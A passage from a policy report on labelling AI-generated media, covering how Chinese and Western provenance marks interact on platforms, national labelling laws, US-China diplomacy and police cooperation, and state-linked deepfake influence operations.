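| OpenAI | Content Credentials, plus other marks on the picture | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Chinese field and a visible mark | 3 of 4 |
| Luma | Visible mark only | 2 of 7 |
| Kling | Chinese field and a visible mark | 1 of 7 |

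Kling did worse than Luma, which suggests that Western platforms mostly ignore the Chinese field. HappyHorse did much better, but that doesn't show that the platforms read its label. YouTube, for example, labelled a HappyHorse video and a Luma video, and it has an internal detection system that doesn't depend on marks. TikTok labelled both Chinese videos but not Kling's picture. Its parent company, ByteDance, handles Chinese labels in China and may have reused some of its software for them, though the test doesn't show whether it did. Content Credentials didn't guarantee a label either, since TikTok and YouTube labelled nothing from OpenAI.

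CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, writes Content Credentials, so at least one Chinese company can already produce the Western kind of mark.

Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test Chinese platforms, so the reverse case has to be inferred from the rules. An American-made video posted on Douyin with its Content Credentials intact would have no AIGC field. If Douyin's software ignores the credentials, the platform has to rely on the uploader's honesty or its own detector. If the software reads them, it is unclear whether the platform should tell viewers that the video is synthetic or only that it is suspected to be.

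A company could put both the Chinese label and a C2PA manifest in one file, because they are stored in different places. But Chinese law also requires each platform to write its own name and item number into the Chinese metadata field, which changes the file. The C2PA fingerprint normally covers the metadata, so a checking program would then report that someone had altered the file. A platform can avoid this by signing a new manifest that records its change, but no Chinese rule requires one.

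A shared metadata field is an easier way to connect the two systems. *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*, from the news industry's standards body, IPTC, describes a field called Digital Source Type, which records in a standard code how a file was made. Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google already use it, and C2PA has adopted it. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, the picture from Meta's AI tool had only this code, and Instagram and TikTok labelled it, though X did not. If Kling wrote the same code beside the Chinese field, some Western platforms would probably recognise its output, at almost no cost to the company.

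Even compatible marks are often lost when a video moves from one country's platforms to another's, because people usually move a video by downloading it and uploading it again. When researchers downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had stripped out most of the original marks. Only TikTok consistently added its own to the files.

### Whether governments should want compatible marks

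Making Chinese and Western metadata compatible would have political consequences. Suppose a student in Chengdu uses a Chinese app to make a satirical clip about an official, and a friend abroad posts it on X. The file's metadata contains the app's number for that clip. X can't interpret the number because, according to IPTC, no global system of content numbers exists. But the app company knows who the student is and must help the police. If Western platforms preserved the Chinese metadata, anyone who downloaded the clip could pass the number to the Chinese authorities, who could then find the student.

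The sceptics are right on this point. Western engineers who translate between the two systems can avoid the danger by keeping the statement that AI made the file and dropping the number. European viewers would lose nothing, but the CAC would probably object, because the number makes the content traceable.

Chinese regulators also have reasons to want cooperation. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) points out that Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's overseas video service, adds no visible watermark to its output by default. People in China can reach it through a virtual private network and post the results at home. The lab concludes that closing this gap would probably require international coordination on provenance standards, since no country can govern such content alone.

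International standards bodies have mostly built on the Western system. According to *Content ARCs* (2025), version 2 of the C2PA specification was on a fast track by March 2025 to become an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, under the draft number ISO/DIS 22144. JPEG Trust, a joint standard of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, had already adopted version 1 and is technically compatible with it, though it calls the manifest a "Trust Manifest".

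ISO and the IEC also work with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, in a collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity. In July 2025 the collaboration published a survey of existing standards and a paper for policymakers. This work helps governments see which standards exist and where the gaps are, but it can't require any of them to use a particular mark.

China belongs to all three bodies, but its labelling standard remains a national one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a guide in August 2025 on how to embed the label in six kinds of image file, including JPEG and PNG. Secrecy is therefore not the obstacle, since any foreign company with a reason to read the labels could write a program to do so.

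Companies will probably make their marks partly compatible before governments do. The AI Act now requires any provider that offers its system in the EU, including Chinese ones such as Kling, to make its marks interoperable where feasible. A Chinese company that wants European customers therefore has to produce marks that European software can read. Governments are much less likely to formally recognize each other's marks. The CAC would have to accept foreign files that can't be traced to a verified user, and European regulators would have to accept labels that don't have to be signed.

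### Which model other countries follow

Other governments have been able to copy from both the Chinese and Western models. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), South Korea modelled its AI bill on the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to say so and to disclose realistic synthetic images, sound and video, though works of art can carry a less intrusive notice. Ordinary users don't have to label content.

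India's rules are closer to China's. Since 20 February 2026, its amended information technology rules have required large social media companies to ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic posts. Companies must also embed lasting metadata where feasible, and neither they nor their users may remove it. But India has no equivalent of China's algorithm registry.

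| Country | Rule | Who has to label | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | AI businesses | EU |
| India | Amended IT rules, in force February 2026 | AI tools, uploaders and platforms | China |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | Toolmakers embed marks; businesses that use the tools disclose | EU |
| Spain | Government bill, March 2025 | As in the AI Act | EU |

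Spain had no real choice of model, because the AI Act binds it directly and its bill mainly provides for enforcement. Elsewhere in the EU, *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) reports that France is planning a labelling bill and that Romania is drafting a law, in response to deepfakes that appeared in 2023.

Vietnam combines European-style labelling rules with internet controls that look more like China's. Its AI law divides the work between toolmakers and the businesses that use their tools, much as the EU's does. But Vietnam also requires social media users to verify their accounts, usually with a telephone number, and gives officials broad powers to order posts removed. If the sceptics are right, what happens to a person who posts a deepfake in a given country depends mostly on older law, so diplomats can learn little about it by counting the countries with labelling laws.

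India holds competitive elections and has also adopted platform checks, so the checks are not necessarily a sign of authoritarian intent. The same duty may develop differently there than in China, because Indian courts can review the rules, while Chinese courts can't review a statute.

### What diplomats have discussed

Governments have agreed about labels in general terms. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-drafted resolution on AI that encouraged tools such as watermarking or labelling to help people tell authentic from synthetic content. China was one of its many co-sponsors. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, world leaders also called on companies to use labels, watermarks and certificates of authenticity. Neither text is binding or specifies what a label should record, so the two sides could support both texts without settling their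 disagreement.

Synthetic media has had little place in high-level talks since then. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the official account of the Beijing talks on 14 May, doesn't mention AI. Five days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. The spokesperson named no topics. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

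The agenda then moved to other dangers. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the talks would cover the risks of the most powerful models. After the leaders met in Washington on 24 September, the Chinese account quoted Xi as saying that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Neither leader mentions deepfakes in the remarks on AI that Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) quotes from that account, though Xi's phrase could cover them. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

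One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that Chinese officials have reason to discuss misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication because they worry that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China. Deceptive synthetic media, such as a fake celebrity selling eggs, is a lower priority for presidents.

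The wider meetings have added little. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue lists safety, human rights and the compatibility of national rules among its subjects but doesn't single out synthetic media. In their September article on deepfakes, Xin and Wang called for better cross-border law enforcement but cited nothing that delegates had said or decided in Geneva.

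In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It said the organization would spread AI to developing countries and bring national rules closer together, and deepfakes were not a main aim. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If some of those countries buy Chinese video tools, the files they receive may carry the Chinese label even though the countries have not adopted any standard.

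Stan reports that Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. That leaves few forums where countries could reach a general agreement. Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents were due to meet again in November at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in China. APEC commitments are voluntary, so a statement there about deepfakes would not change any country's rules.

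### Police cooperation

Police cooperation has gone much further than diplomacy. In spring 2026, Chinese, American and Emirati police jointly raided fraud operations in Dubai, the first time the three had done so. According to Global Times' *前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026), the Chinese police ministry counted 276 arrests at nine sites. The FBI reported 300 arrests, $300 million in seized assets and thousands of trafficked workers freed. The fraudsters had courted people on social media and persuaded them to invest in cryptocurrency.

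In September, China launched an international alliance against telecom and online fraud with 46 founding members, according to Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026). Chinese police had just helped break up gangs in Madagascar, where fraud operators had moved as pressure grew in Southeast Asia. More than 20,000 suspects had been arrested and sent back to China from other countries in 2026.

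The Dubai case supports the optimists because police can cooperate against fraud without their governments agreeing about synthetic media. Reported accounts of the case mention no AI. Fraud is a crime everywhere, and the gangs steal from people in both countries, so police need not agree on why a cloned voice is harmful. The same cooperation would cover a fraudster who uses a deepfake to pose as a lover or a manager, without any new agreement.

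Further cooperation on fraud is very likely, though it depends on relations between the US and Chinese governments. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told Global Times that police cooperation shrinks when Washington puts more pressure on China. Wu also said that this cooperation, once mostly about drugs and illegal migration, now covers online fraud and crimes against children.

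Wu's point about children is relevant to sexual deepfakes. Western law on sexual images of adults is based on consent, while Chinese law is based on obscenity. Officials on both sides regard sexual images of children as criminal, so cooperation is more likely on those than on images of adults.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows that sexual deepfakes of adults are difficult to cover in a treaty. China and the EU signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It covers online fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent. However, it defines an intimate image as a recording that was private when it was made, which doesn't describe an ordinary photograph that software has altered to make the person look naked. Governments may go further in their own laws, but the treaty does not cover this new problem.

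The convention could also extend police cooperation to political cases. It lets countries ask one another for electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. China's offence of spreading false disaster reports, which carries up to seven years, would qualify. Once the convention is in force, Chinese police could ask a European country for the account details of someone who had posted fake images of a flood, or real ones that officials had called fake. The country could refuse, for example if it believed the purpose was to punish political opinions, but its officials would have to recognise that purpose from the request.

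### Influence operations and political content

The hardest obstacle to coordination is the use of synthetic media abroad by people linked to the Chinese state. *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), published in *China Brief*, a journal of the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the Chinese government restricts deepfakes at home while hoping to use them for influence overseas. Its main evidence is Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that spreads pro-Chinese messages and attacks critics across many platforms. Researchers and American prosecutors have linked the network to the Ministry of Public Security, one of the three bodies that issued the deep synthesis provisions. If they are right, a ministry that helps administer China's rules against synthetic fake news is also behind a network that has spread manipulated media abroad.

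China Brief also describes altered videos from before Taiwan's 2024 election that used a synthetic version of candidate Lai Ching-te's voice to make him appear to support a coalition between rival parties and comment on scandals in his own. On election day, a false report of stabbings at polling stations spread with an edited photograph of a bloodied victim. The photograph came from a media outlet controlled by the Communist Party in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. Much of the rest of the article predicts what China might do with better tools. It acknowledges that earlier operations had no measurable impact, so the evidence is stronger that such operations exist than that they work.

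Chinese officials deny the accusations. In September 2023, after Microsoft said that suspected Chinese operatives were using AI-made images to influence American voters, China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that the claim was full of prejudice and malicious speculation, and that China supported the safe use of AI. The following month, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Taken literally, that would forbid most of what Spamouflage does. But the Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would not consider anything it does there to be interference in another country.

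Chinese officials can also point to a 2024 Reuters report that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit China's covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines.

China has also been a target of synthetic media. In 2025, after the actor Yu Menglong died and fans questioned the official explanation, AI-made videos of huge anti-government rallies spread on TikTok, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media. The videos bore the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora and came from an account called "Team Taiwan Value". The news agency AFP found them false, and there was no evidence of any large rally.

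Western fact-checkers and Chinese police would both call those videos fake. But the fact-checkers would have defended real footage of a rally, while the police would probably have removed it too. An agreement to act against "false information" would not resolve this disagreement over real footage.

A general agreement on political content is therefore very unlikely. Chinese officials won't accept an outside judge of what counts as a rumour, and American officials would struggle to defend one under the First Amendment even if they wanted to. The American side also has fewer people to do the work, because in 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI task force on foreign influence and the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation.

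China and the United States might at least be able to tell each other when a video is fake, since that doesn't require them to agree about censorship. In a crisis over Taiwan, a fake video of an American admiral announcing a blockade, or of a Chinese general ordering an attack, could frighten both governments into acting before anyone had checked it. Each would want to know within minutes whether the other's officer had really spoken. The incident channel they agreed on in September would be a natural place to ask, as would the military crisis communications that CBS News says they promised to speed up.
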